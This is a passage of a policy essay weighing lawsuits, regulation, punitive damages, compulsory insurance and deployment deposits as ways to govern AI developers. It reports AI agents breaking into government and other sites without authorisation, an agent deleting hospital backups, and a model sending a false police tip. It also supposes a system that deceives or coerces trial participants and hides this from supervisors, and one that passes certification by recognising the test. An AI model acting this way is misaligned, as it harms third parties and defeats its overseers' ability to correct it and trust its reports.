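The task force's statement is also somewhat inconsistent with a policy of relying on lawsuits, because the administration responded to a real incident without waiting for a victim to sue. The task force's leaders wanted prompt reports, explanations and safeguards, which are all forms of accountability. They also wanted Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to anyone it had harmed, which resembles compensation without a court.

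### Near misses

If the police in Philadelphia had arrested someone because of the false tip, that person would have been harmed and might have sued Anthropic, whose lawyers would then have had to explain how its model came to send the tip. Because there was no arrest, hardly anyone had a reason to sue, even though a developer can learn as much about a fault from a harmless incident as from a harmful one.

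The dates show how long it took for some of these incidents to become public.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who brought it to light | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for METR | 9 September |
| Attempts on Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce | 30 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | 9 October |
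| Attempt on the Education Department | 17 June | Transluce | 25 September |
| SEC and Census Bureau | Summer | OpenAI | 25 September |

No law required companies to report incidents, so the public depended on companies choosing to disclose them and researchers happening to find them. Transluce was lucky that the agents had used public web services that keep records of requests. If the agents had gone directly to the government sites, the only records might have been in logs that outsiders cannot read. Competition and embarrassment also encouraged disclosure. Anthropic began its first search after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in. But these pressures could disappear if companies came to think that disclosing incidents caused them more trouble than keeping quiet.

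A duty to report near misses would have to cover unauthorised access even when it does no damage. It would also need a sensible lower limit, because officials would not have time to read the serious reports if developers had to report every odd request among hundreds of millions of transcripts. ABC News reports that OpenAI says its own notices do not always mean that a security incident has occurred.

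A law that requires developers to report intrusions promptly also has to require them to monitor their agents while they are running, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January intrusion. If OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing on 17 June, even a well-drafted duty to report would not have given the Education Department an early warning.

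## When do damages prevent more harm than rules, and when less?

The threat of a lawsuit gave OpenAI little reason to keep its agents off the Education Department's website, because the department had almost nothing to sue over. A developer whose agent might destroy a hospital's records has more to fear from a lawsuit. Economists have long studied when the threat of lawsuits is enough to prevent accidents, and when a government does better to require precautions.

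The usual starting point is a pair of 1983 papers by Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* identifies four factors that should decide between damages and rules. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* puts three of them into a formula.

### Shavell's four factors

The answer depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A man cutting down a tree in his garden knows better than any official whether it will hit the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to let him decide how careful to be and charge him for any damage. Officials know enough to forbid speeding past a school, and they may know more than a company about a chemical whose effects only an epidemiologist can detect. An AI developer knows most about its model's test results and how its customers use the model, but a government may know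 more about biological weapons or attacks on its own networks.

Another factor is whether the company could pay. A firm with $1 million in assets loses the same amount in a $1 million accident as in a $100 million one, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to prevent the larger one. Shavell had in mind hotel fires, collapsing dams and nuclear accidents.

The company may also expect that nobody will sue. A patient with lung cancer may be unable to tell whether the cause was his workplace, medical X-rays or bad luck, and some harms are spread across so many people that no single victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, sees the same difficulty with AI, because its harms tend to be systemic and hard to trace to a cause, and may still be only risks. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins, so they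 would never have sued.

The remaining factor is the cost of running each system. A regulator has to check firms whether or not they hurt anyone, while a court acts only after an accident. In Shavell's numerical example, about three firms in 10,000 have an accident, and each accident costs the legal system about $200. That averages six cents a firm, which is less than any inspection would cost.

But lawsuits are expensive once they start. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, with most of the rest going to lawyers' fees and administration. A federal programme that compensates vaccine injuries outside the ordinary courts delivers about 85%. Administrative cost is probably the least important factor for frontier AI, because a regulator would have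 only a handful of developers to inspect.

### The model

In Shavell's model, a firm spends an amount *x* on care. The chance of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as the firm spends more, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If an accident happens, it does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x + p(x)h*

The total cost of a risk is the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. To minimize it, a firm should keep spending on precautions as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Judge Hand's formula for negligence is based on the same reasoning.

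A firm that fears only a lawsuit adds up its costs differently. Let *q* be the chance that someone sues after an accident, and *y* the firm's assets. It then minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where min(*h, y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full, this is the same as the first formula, and liability alone produces ideal care. Otherwise the firm takes too little. More dangerous firms still take more care than safer ones, but only until the harm reaches the value of their assets. Beyond that point, extra danger makes no difference to what they spend. (Shavell assumes strict liability, but says that a negligence rule would give much the same results.)

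A regulator can order firms to take care regardless of their assets or whether anyone would sue them. But in the model, it knows only how potential harm is distributed across the industry, not how much harm each firm could do, so it sets a single standard suited to the average firm. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little.

Shavell illustrates this with firms whose accidents would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every thousand-dollar amount equally likely. If a firm spends *x* dollars on care, its chance of an accident is *p(x)* = e^(−0.1*x*), so every extra $23 cuts the chance to about a tenth. The ideal spending for a firm that would do *h* dollars of harm is 10 ln(0.1*h*), which is about $69 for the least harmful firm and $92 for the most harmful. The best uniform standard is $86.12, the ideal amount for a firm that would do $55,000 of harm.

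The table compares three situations. It shows the average cost per firm, including both care and expected harm, calculated from Shavell's formulas. If every firm took ideal care, the average would be $94.62.

| Firm's assets and chance of a lawsuit | Cost with liability alone | Cost with the $86.12 standard alone | Best standard if both apply | Cost with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $70 | $94.73 |
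| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $76 | $96.04 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $86.12 | $96.12 |

Shavell reports that liability does better than the standard in the top two rows and worse in the bottom one. The top and bottom results are clear, but the middle one is almost a tie. By his own formulas, the standard does better there by about five cents, so it is safer to read that row as the point where the two approaches are equally good.

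When damages and rules both apply, the regulator can usually lower its standard. In the top row, the fear of lawsuits already makes most firms spend more than $70, and the standard affects only those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm. In the middle row, it affects those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm. In the bottom row, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so the regulator has to set it at the full $86.12.

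### A trillion-dollar accident

Shavell's dollar amounts mean nothing for AI, but the ratios can still be useful. Suppose a system could do $1 trillion of harm, its developer has assets of $200 billion, and there is a 50% chance that anyone would sue. The developer then expects to pay

0.5 × $200 billion = $100 billion

if the accident happens. That is a tenth of the harm. In Shavell's example, a firm that expects to pay a tenth of the harm chooses a level of care at which an accident is ten times as likely as it should be.

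The tenfold figure depends on how quickly care reduces risk, which nobody knows for AI. If the chance of an accident were 1/(1 + *x*) instead, the accident would still be more likely than it should be, but by a factor of about 3.2 rather than ten.

The developer's limited assets account for most of the gap. Even if a lawsuit were certain, the developer would pay for only a fifth of the harm. Laws that make it easier to sue, such as the European Union's presumptions about defects, could therefore at most halve the risk in this example. Reducing it further would take something like compulsory insurance or rules about the precautions themselves. A regulator that set a standard for this one developer could badly underestimate the harm and still do better than liability, as long as its estimate was above $100 billion.

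In the hospital case, by contrast, damages should work fairly well, at least where the law lets the victims recover. If the lost records and the patient's injury cost $5 million, the developer can easily pay, the hospital knows who supplied the agent, and the hospital and the patient both have good reason to sue. The same company can therefore have strong reasons to prevent ordinary accidents but weak reasons to prevent a catastrophe.

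Whether liability is strict or based on negligence also matters when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had been careful, in which case it would owe nothing.

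This result is awkward for Weil, who wants strict liability precisely because of the largest risks. It assumes that juries would reward the extra care after a trillion-dollar disaster, and it is hard to be confident that they would. But Ramakrishnan's argument requires only a modest chance of this, because the company's survival would be at stake.

### When nobody knows how large the harm could be

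In Shavell's basic model, every firm knows exactly how much harm it could do. An extension splits the harm into two parts. The firm knows one part, which depends on its own circumstances, and the regulator knows the other, which is the same for every firm but too technical to communicate easily. A firm that underestimates the regulator's part takes even less care than in the basic model, while overestimating it partly offsets the firm's weak incentives to take care.

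In Shavell's example, the part that only the regulator knows is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and firms act as if it were the average. They have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit. Liability alone still beats a uniform standard at all three values. But if the hidden part is $20,000, the best policy is to add a standard of $81 to liability, and if it is $0, the regulator should add no standard. A government with secret intelligence about biological weapons might be in a similar position, since it may find it easier to order a precaution than to explain the reason.

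Frontier AI fits even this version badly, because the developer and the regulator may both not know how much damage an AI system with new abilities could do, or how much another $10 million of testing would reduce the risk. The model compares two ways of using what people already know. It has no stage at which anyone learns more, though learning more may be the most valuable precaution for AI.

Ramakrishnan argues that liability makes this worse. If a developer tests its agent and finds that it deletes backups in one run out of 1,000, the hospital can use that result as evidence against it. The developer can no longer say that it didn't know, and if it releases the agent anyway, it may owe punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that never ran the test would have no such result on record. Strict liability would only partly solve this, because proof that the company knew of the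 danger could still increase the award.

Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation. Ramakrishnan thinks it is more worrying in AI, where everyone else depends on the companies to discover the risks because they have so much of the expertise. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate, and should give independent people the power to check that they do.

He doesn't measure how strong this effect is in AI companies, and there is some evidence against it. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for intrusions by its models and published what it found, although each result could have helped someone sue. A careful record of testing can also help a company show it took reasonable care. The temptation is probably strongest for a company that expects bad results.

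The model also leaves out some important features of AI policy:

- Regulators can see some signs of danger, such as the computing power behind a model, so they don't have to impose the same standard on every company. This makes regulation look better than it does in the model.
- Care is more than an amount of money. The biggest decision may be whether to release a system at all.
- The regulator in the model sets its standard without political pressure and firms obey it. New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests that neither can be taken for granted.

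Weil's case for strict liability rests partly on his view that courts in negligence cases seldom question the decision to release a model. Ramakrishnan replies that they can and sometimes do. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case, which held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, a judge said that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play it there. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would have much sympathy for a developer whose defence was that nobody could have made its model safe.

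### Does anyone have to agree on the risk first?

Experts disagree about whether advanced AI is a minor risk or could kill everyone, and Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, thinks this is a reason to rely on damages. A legislature has to agree on how dangerous the technology is before it imposes costly safety rules. If it can't, the rules may be far too strict or far too weak. Liability doesn't require this agreement because developers pay only for harm that actually happens, so a developer that causes none pays nothing.

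Weil adds that rules, unlike strict liability, give companies little reason to do more than is required. This matters most for outsiders such as the hospital's patient, who never chose the agent and cannot switch to a competitor as a dissatisfied customer can.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) responds to the objection that courts can't estimate the risks of AI. He points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks to decide how strict to be, and must do it before anything has gone wrong. A jury deciding damages at least knows how one system failed.

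Weil is right that a legislature doesn't have to settle the argument, but the developer still has to judge the danger for itself. A company whose managers think the danger is imaginary will not spend much to avoid liability for it. In Shavell's extension, the threat of damages does least to change the behaviour of firms that underestimate the harm in this way. Regulation doesn't depend on persuading the managers, which is an advantage if officials have better judgement and a disadvantage if they don't.

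Weil also acknowledges that his plan for catastrophic risks relies on smaller accidents to reveal the danger first, so it would fail if a system gave no such warning. He accepts that liability can't reach every harm. If one company publishes a powerful model and its rivals become more reckless to keep up, no court would make that company pay for a rival's accident. Liability is also a poor way to fund safety research, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as a public good, because the research benefits every developer, including those that contributed nothing.

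a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* also prefers liability to rules about development, but wants much less of it to fall on developers. The venture capital firm argues that a government that wants less fraud should prosecute fraudsters, instead of asking everyone who builds a general-purpose tool to assess how somebody might misuse it. It says that audits and impact assessments cost start-ups scarce time and money, while large companies can easily afford them. Courts would presume that the user is liable for what he or she prompts a system to produce, unless the developer was clearly responsible. The firm would also like lawmakers to consider capping damages.

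a16z says openly that it has a financial interest in the AI market. Its argument about fraud is a good one where a person deliberately uses a tool to commit a crime, since that person knows what he is doing. It is much weaker for accidents like the hospital's, where the user wanted nothing unlawful and knew less about the agent than its developer did. It has little to say about the intrusions of 2026, many of which happened in developers' own tests.

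In Shavell's formula, a cap on damages has the same effect as a shortage of assets. A developer with $200 billion in assets and liability capped at $1 billion would take no more care than one with $1 billion in assets. The cap would make little difference to ordinary accidents, but it would remove most of the reason to prevent very large ones unless rules provided another.

### Can courts do the job?

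Dean Ball has written some of the most detailed criticism of relying on lawsuits, but he thinks tort law is reasonably well suited to the many kinds of harm that people and businesses will cause when they use AI, because judges can respond to harms that have happened instead of ones that politicians imagine. He doubts that it suits the development of the most advanced models.

Most tort cases settle or fail early, so few produce findings of fact that other companies could learn from. Juries also award very different amounts for similar injuries. If awards are close to random, a developer can't tell how much a particular precaution would save it, and the incentive in Shavell's formula becomes less clear.

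Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent extreme events, because managers tend to put them out of mind. He adds that nobody has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. Shavell's model assumes perfectly rational firms that give a one-in-a-million disaster its exact weight. If Ball is right about real managers, damages would do too little to prevent catastrophes, even at a company that could afford to pay for the harm.

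Instead, he would prefer that government-licensed private bodies certify developers that volunteer for inspection. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits in return.

Other critics think courts are too slow. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper sued in 2023, and by May 2026 the court's list of filings had more than 1,300 entries and no decision appeared close. In the first months of 2026, the list grew from 1,082 entries to 1,266, while over roughly the same period Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled, from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

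Wilf-Townsend thinks delay also changes who wins in court. Once businesses across the economy depend on a technology, a judge will hesitate to rule that its makers built it unlawfully, even if the legal arguments are evenly balanced. Delay can also hold back useful products, because a company that might use AI in health care can't tell what it would owe after a mistake and may decide to wait.

Weil replies that developers change their behaviour because they expect to pay damages, and that a legislature could create this expectation at once by passing a clear liability statute. This would avoid the wait for precedents but not the delay between an accident and the verdict, during which a developer may release several new models and the people who made the decision may have changed jobs. Van der Merwe and colleagues, with whom Weil was arguing, preferred to use tort law to fill gaps until proper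 regulation arrives.

A slow lawsuit matters less for the hospital's patient, who will still want compensation in three years, than for other hospitals that run the same agent and need the fault corrected this week.

### What happened in other industries

Nobody has yet measured how liability affects AI developers, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Economists have studied liability most closely in medical devices, mainly asking whether lawsuits discourage companies from inventing things.

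In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients who could no longer recover much from Vitek sued DuPont, a far richer company that had supplied the polymer. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants, and large suppliers began refusing to sell materials to makers of all kinds of implants. Galasso and Luo (2019) used this episode as a natural experiment in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those products had problems of their own.

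After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. Foreign companies, which could more easily buy polymers from suppliers outside the United States, had a smaller decline than American ones. This suggests that the loss of supplies caused much of the fall. The suppliers themselves invented almost as much as before, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

Congress exempted the suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents recovered gradually over the next four or five years. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure doesn't subtract the injuries some of those devices might have caused, so we can't tell from it whether the lawsuits did more harm than good.

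Lawsuits against manufacturers had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending against a major group of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, it became roughly 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product of the same type. Its other product lines were unaffected, it kept patenting at the same rate, and applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices that companies introduced during or after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones, judging by the share of problem reports that involved death or injury.

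For 20 years, the FDA kept reports of problems with about 100 types of device in a database that the public couldn't see. Galasso and Luo's 2024 study also found that whether reports were public substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. Illinois will keep individual reports of AI incidents confidential, so victims of AI accidents there may be in a similar position. If so, officials would learn more about the risks, but developers would have less reason to fear a lawsuit.

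Galasso and Luo describe two earlier studies that linked liability to more invention. Viscusi and Moore showed in 1993 that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. This was only a correlation, and companies in risky industries may do more research for other reasons. In 2017 Galasso and Luo found that states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice then had fewer medical device patents, presumably because doctors had less use for devices that prevent mistakes.

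Economic theory can explain both results. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to invent safer products. But courts make errors, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) point out in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, and if a careful company can't be sure of winning, some useful businesses will never start. In their theory, a government can sometimes encourage activity by setting safety standards in advance, because companies that meet them face less risk in court.

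These studies are a weak guide to the largest dangers of AI. Most count patents and new products instead of accidents, and none involves a harm large enough to bankrupt the whole industry. The FDA was already supervising medical devices, so the improvement in safety after lawsuits shows what liability can add to regulation but is weak evidence of what liability does alone.

The implant study may be the most relevant, because AI has a similar chain of suppliers. A few large companies sell general-purpose models to thousands of smaller firms, which turn them into products for particular jobs. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw. If hospitals accounted for 1% of a developer's revenue and most of its lawsuits, the developer might stop selling to them. That would prevent some accidents like the one with the deleted backups, but hospitals would also lose tools that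 worked well.

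## What if the harm is larger than anyone can pay?

An AI developer that fears lawsuits over hospital accidents can stop selling to hospitals. The prospect of lawsuits over a disaster that kills a million people would deter it less than the death toll suggests, because it can't lose more than it owns. At $10 million a life, a little less than American regulators use, the damages would be $10 trillion. A developer with $200 billion in assets would be bankrupt after the first 20,000 deaths and, as Weil points out in Noema, would then have no financial reason to care how much worse the harm got.

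A disaster that killed everyone would leave no claimant, court or company, so the right to sue over it deters nobody. How much this matters depends on how much of the total risk comes from such disasters. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation isn't feasible. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion.

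Several proposals would make developers pay for these risks while they still can.

### Punitive damages for a disaster that didn't happen

American courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually because the defendant was malicious or reckless. Weil would also use them when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one.

He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them instead of telling its supervisors, and some of them fall ill. The patients can already sue over their injuries. But the company had released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and it couldn't have been confident that the harm would stop at a few sick patients. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula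 for the punitive damages that each claimant should receive:

*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

- *N* is the expected harm from disasters for which nobody could collect compensation.
- *CP* is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is all the compensable harm that the company should have expected from the system.
- *EP* measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If halving the expected injury also halves that risk, *EP* is 1. If it reduces the risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.
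- *EA* is the average of the same measure across all the compensable harm.

Suppose the clinical trial system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, so that *N* is $80 billion. The company should have expected $400 million of compensable harm, and the patients in the trial suffered $4 million of it, or 1%. If protecting them would have reduced the extinction risk by an average amount, they would receive

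$80 billion × 1% × 1 = $800 million

on top of their $4 million.

The patient in the hospital case might get almost no punitive damages. An ordinary program that blocked the deletion of backups would have protected her, but it would not have made the underlying model less dangerous, so *EP* would be close to zero. Weil wants courts to give *EP* a lot of weight. Otherwise, as he acknowledges in replies to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, companies could prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk.

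Somebody also has to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. The total would be a minimum, since the list could miss something. A jury would choose a figure from the range that reasonable experts might have given before the release. For AI that range could be enormous. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another at one in 10,000, the patients' award would be $800 million using the first estimate and $80 billion using the second.

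American law would also have to change. Weil accepts that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. He thinks a legislature is more likely than the courts to change this. But in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that the Constitution would rarely allow punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation. The patients' $800 million in punitive damages is 200 times their compensation.

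The proposal is weakest when smaller accidents are rare. Suppose the only smaller accident the system might cause has a 10% chance of happening and would do $400 million of harm. The expected harm, *CT*, is $40 million. If the accident happens, the company owes its victims $400 million in compensation, which is ten times *CT*, and $800 billion in punitive damages, which is ten times *N*. The award has to be this large because the company has a 90% chance of never paying it. But few companies could pay $800 billion, so bankruptcy limits deterrence again.

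If a system behaves well until it is capable of a catastrophe, there is no earlier case in which a court could award damages. Weil would also make insurance compulsory, partly to guard against developers that expect few smaller accidents to come first. Before training or releasing an advanced system, a company would have to persuade an insurer to sell it a policy, and the required cover would grow with the system's dangerous capabilities. He was due to present this idea at Harvard College (2026) in February, alongside strict liability and punitive damages.

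### Insurers as regulators

A company that would go bankrupt in a disaster has no reason to insure against the part of the loss it would never pay. If the law makes it buy insurance, it pays for some of that risk every year. An insurer that expects a 1% annual chance of paying out $2 billion has to charge at least $20 million a year, and it may lower the premium if the company becomes safer. The insurer can also inspect the company or refuse to cover it.

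However, insurance can make companies careless, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the answer. The table compares his main conditions with the state of frontier AI.

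| Insurers are most likely to reduce harm if | Does frontier AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|
| Companies would otherwise take too little care | Yes, for catastrophes. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research also helps rivals who didn't pay for it |
| The insurer covers a few large companies and has a lot to lose on each | There are few leading developers, but ordinary policies exclude or limit the worst harms |
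| The insurer specialises in the industry or belongs to its customers, and has little competition | Probably not unless a law brings such an insurer into being |
| The law is stable and clear about who pays, preferably regardless of fault | No |
| The insurer knows what kinds of disaster to expect | Only in part |
| Claims follow soon after the mistake | Sometimes |

Strict liability matters here because an insurer can reduce what it pays either by helping its customer prevent accidents or by helping it avoid blame for them. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on insurance against hacking, which found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about their customers' security. Hiding evidence of carelessness achieves much less under strict liability.

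Trout concludes that insurance could improve frontier AI safety considerably, but only under a carefully designed law. The law would require the few developers at the frontier to each carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. Insurers would have to cover attacks on critical infrastructure and AI assistance with biological weapons, and developers couldn't buy the cover from an insurance company they own. A broader law requiring $100 million of cover for ordinary accidents would achieve little, because the largest companies would insure themselves and insurers would wait for losses before learning much about the risk.

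Private insurers might not sell the cover Trout wants. After talking to people in the industry, he thinks a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of 6% to 10% of the insured amount, and that the market would probably fail for amounts much above $500 million. Governments would then have to press developers to set up an insurer they own jointly, or force existing insurers to share the risk.

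The evidence on whether insurers can price such risks is mixed. They priced nuclear risk well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been more accurate. Insurers priced terrorism much less well. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers typically included it in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and Chicago's O'Hare airport then had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

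According to Trout, insurers can handle a danger they have recognised, even if they are unsure how likely it is, but not one they haven't thought of. Compulsory insurance therefore shares some of the weakness of a list of foreseeable risks. An insurer might ask good questions about biological weapons but none about the behaviour that causes the disaster.

Insurance also can't remove the limit that bankruptcy places on deterrence. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover, which is 2% of a trillion-dollar loss. He found that the largest technology companies could pay $20 billion themselves, though many AI start-ups could not. His figures are from 2025, and the leading start-ups have grown considerably since. To his surprise, he concluded that insurers could do more to counter the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders than to make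 up for developers' inability to pay. To counter them, insurers would have to impose conditions on developers.

### The nuclear model

The United States has required catastrophe insurance for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The reactor's owner assumes all liability to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether the owner or a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also has to give up most of its legal defences, which makes its liability close to strict. In return, the law caps what it can owe. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes who pays after an accident:

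1. The owner's private insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the next part equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. That adds $15 billion.
3. A surcharge of up to 5% on those shared payments raises the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

The law limits owners' shared payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for the full amount. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average first-layer premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor.

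So far, claims under the scheme have been modest. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. No American accident has yet required money from the shared layer.

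Critics call the cap a subsidy because it passes losses above it to victims and taxpayers without charging the industry for them. Without the cap, owners would have to buy more insurance or risk bankruptcy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has done more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because the shared payments apply separately to each reactor.

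The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, defends the cap by pointing out that once a defendant's assets run out, later claimants get nothing, even if they have a right to sue. This is a good argument if the cap is higher than what the company could pay. An electricity company worth $5 billion couldn't pay $16.3 billion alone, so its victims gain from the shared fund. But if a legislature gave the same cap to an AI developer worth $200 billion, victims could lose most of what they might otherwise recover, and the developer would have less reason to prevent a very large disaster.

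Trout favours strict, capped liability for AI developers alone, but only for a narrow set of catastrophes. He thinks a high enough cap would barely weaken incentives, because companies probably don't take much more care once possible losses pass a certain size. That may be true, but he doesn't measure it. The shared fund would also be harder to copy because there are few frontier developers. If six of them had to raise $1 trillion, each would owe about $167 billion. And if only developers could be liable, a company using an agent would have less reason to avoid giving it reckless permissions.

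Nuclear owners also need a licence from a regulator, so the United States has never relied on capped liability alone to keep reactors safe.

### Money at stake before deployment

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) proposes taking money from developers before they deploy a system. It models a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The winner gets a prize worth *V* after investing *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*. If it isn't, each country loses *D*, regardless of which one deployed it.

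A country that holds back suffers just as much if its rival's system fails, so the size of *D* doesn't affect its choice between going first and going second. If the loser gets nothing, going first is better whenever *V* is greater than

*I / π*

Someone who cared about both countries would count the loss twice and wait until *V* was greater than

*(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π*

Tan's solution is a deposit, *B*, that only the country going first can lose. It raises the point at which that country deploys to

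*(I + (1 − π)B) / π*

This matches the better outcome when *B = 2D*, so the deposit must be twice the loss each country would suffer. The table shows the effect if the investment is $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a failure would cost each country $10 trillion.

| Deposit | How large the prize must be before a country deploys |
|---|---|
| None | $111 billion |
| $1 trillion | $222 billion |
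| $20 trillion | $2.33 trillion, the best point for both countries together |

The developer would deposit money with an independent custodian or use it to back a catastrophe bond, which pays out when a stated event occurs. It would lose the money if it deployed the system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Payment can't depend on the catastrophe itself, because there might be nobody left to collect.

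This trigger doesn't quite fit the formula, in which the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the developer were certain to lose the deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 2(1 − *π*)*D* would be enough, which in the example is $2 trillion instead of $20 trillion.

Nobody could post either amount, and Tan accepts that 2*D* is impossible in practice. He argues that a smaller deposit would still make developers more cautious, and that it would work best for severe disasters that people survive. But a country that expects to dominate the world might consider the deposit a reasonable price, so he also proposes promising the loser a share of the prize. It isn't clear who could confiscate a country's deposit. A government could confiscate a company's, but if companies were the competitors, most of the victims would be outside the race, and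 a deposit of twice each competitor's loss would be far too small.

This approach also depends on reliable certification. If the certifier approves a system that behaves safely only because it recognises the test, the developer keeps its money even though the system is still dangerous.

Tan doesn't expect smaller disasters to slow the race by themselves. Such disasters may convince both countries that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* doesn't affect which of them wants to go first. A smaller disaster would help only if governments responded by changing the payoffs, for instance by making the party that deploys pay for the risk. Weil's punitive damages would make that party pay within one country, if its courts could collect them.

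### When the harm crosses borders

A company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American model and give patients in several countries dangerous advice. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses a similar example to show the limits of national liability law. The local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Courts may disagree about which country's law applies and how much to award for an injury, and some victims live in countries with weak courts and little insurance. A catastrophe could be more than any single state can handle.

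Tran looks for models in international schemes for nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental damage. The features that might carry over to AI are strict liability, a single responsible party, and a common fund that pays victims without first settling who was at fault. The closest example is the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, in force since 2015. It requires each member country to have its own compensation system, and all members contribute to an extra fund if the damage exceeds what that system can pay.

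The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the extra fund would provide up to about $57 million for an accident in the United States, less than a thousandth of the damage from Fukushima. A 2007 American law makes nuclear suppliers pay the country's contribution, but in February 2025 the government was still working out how to divide it among them.

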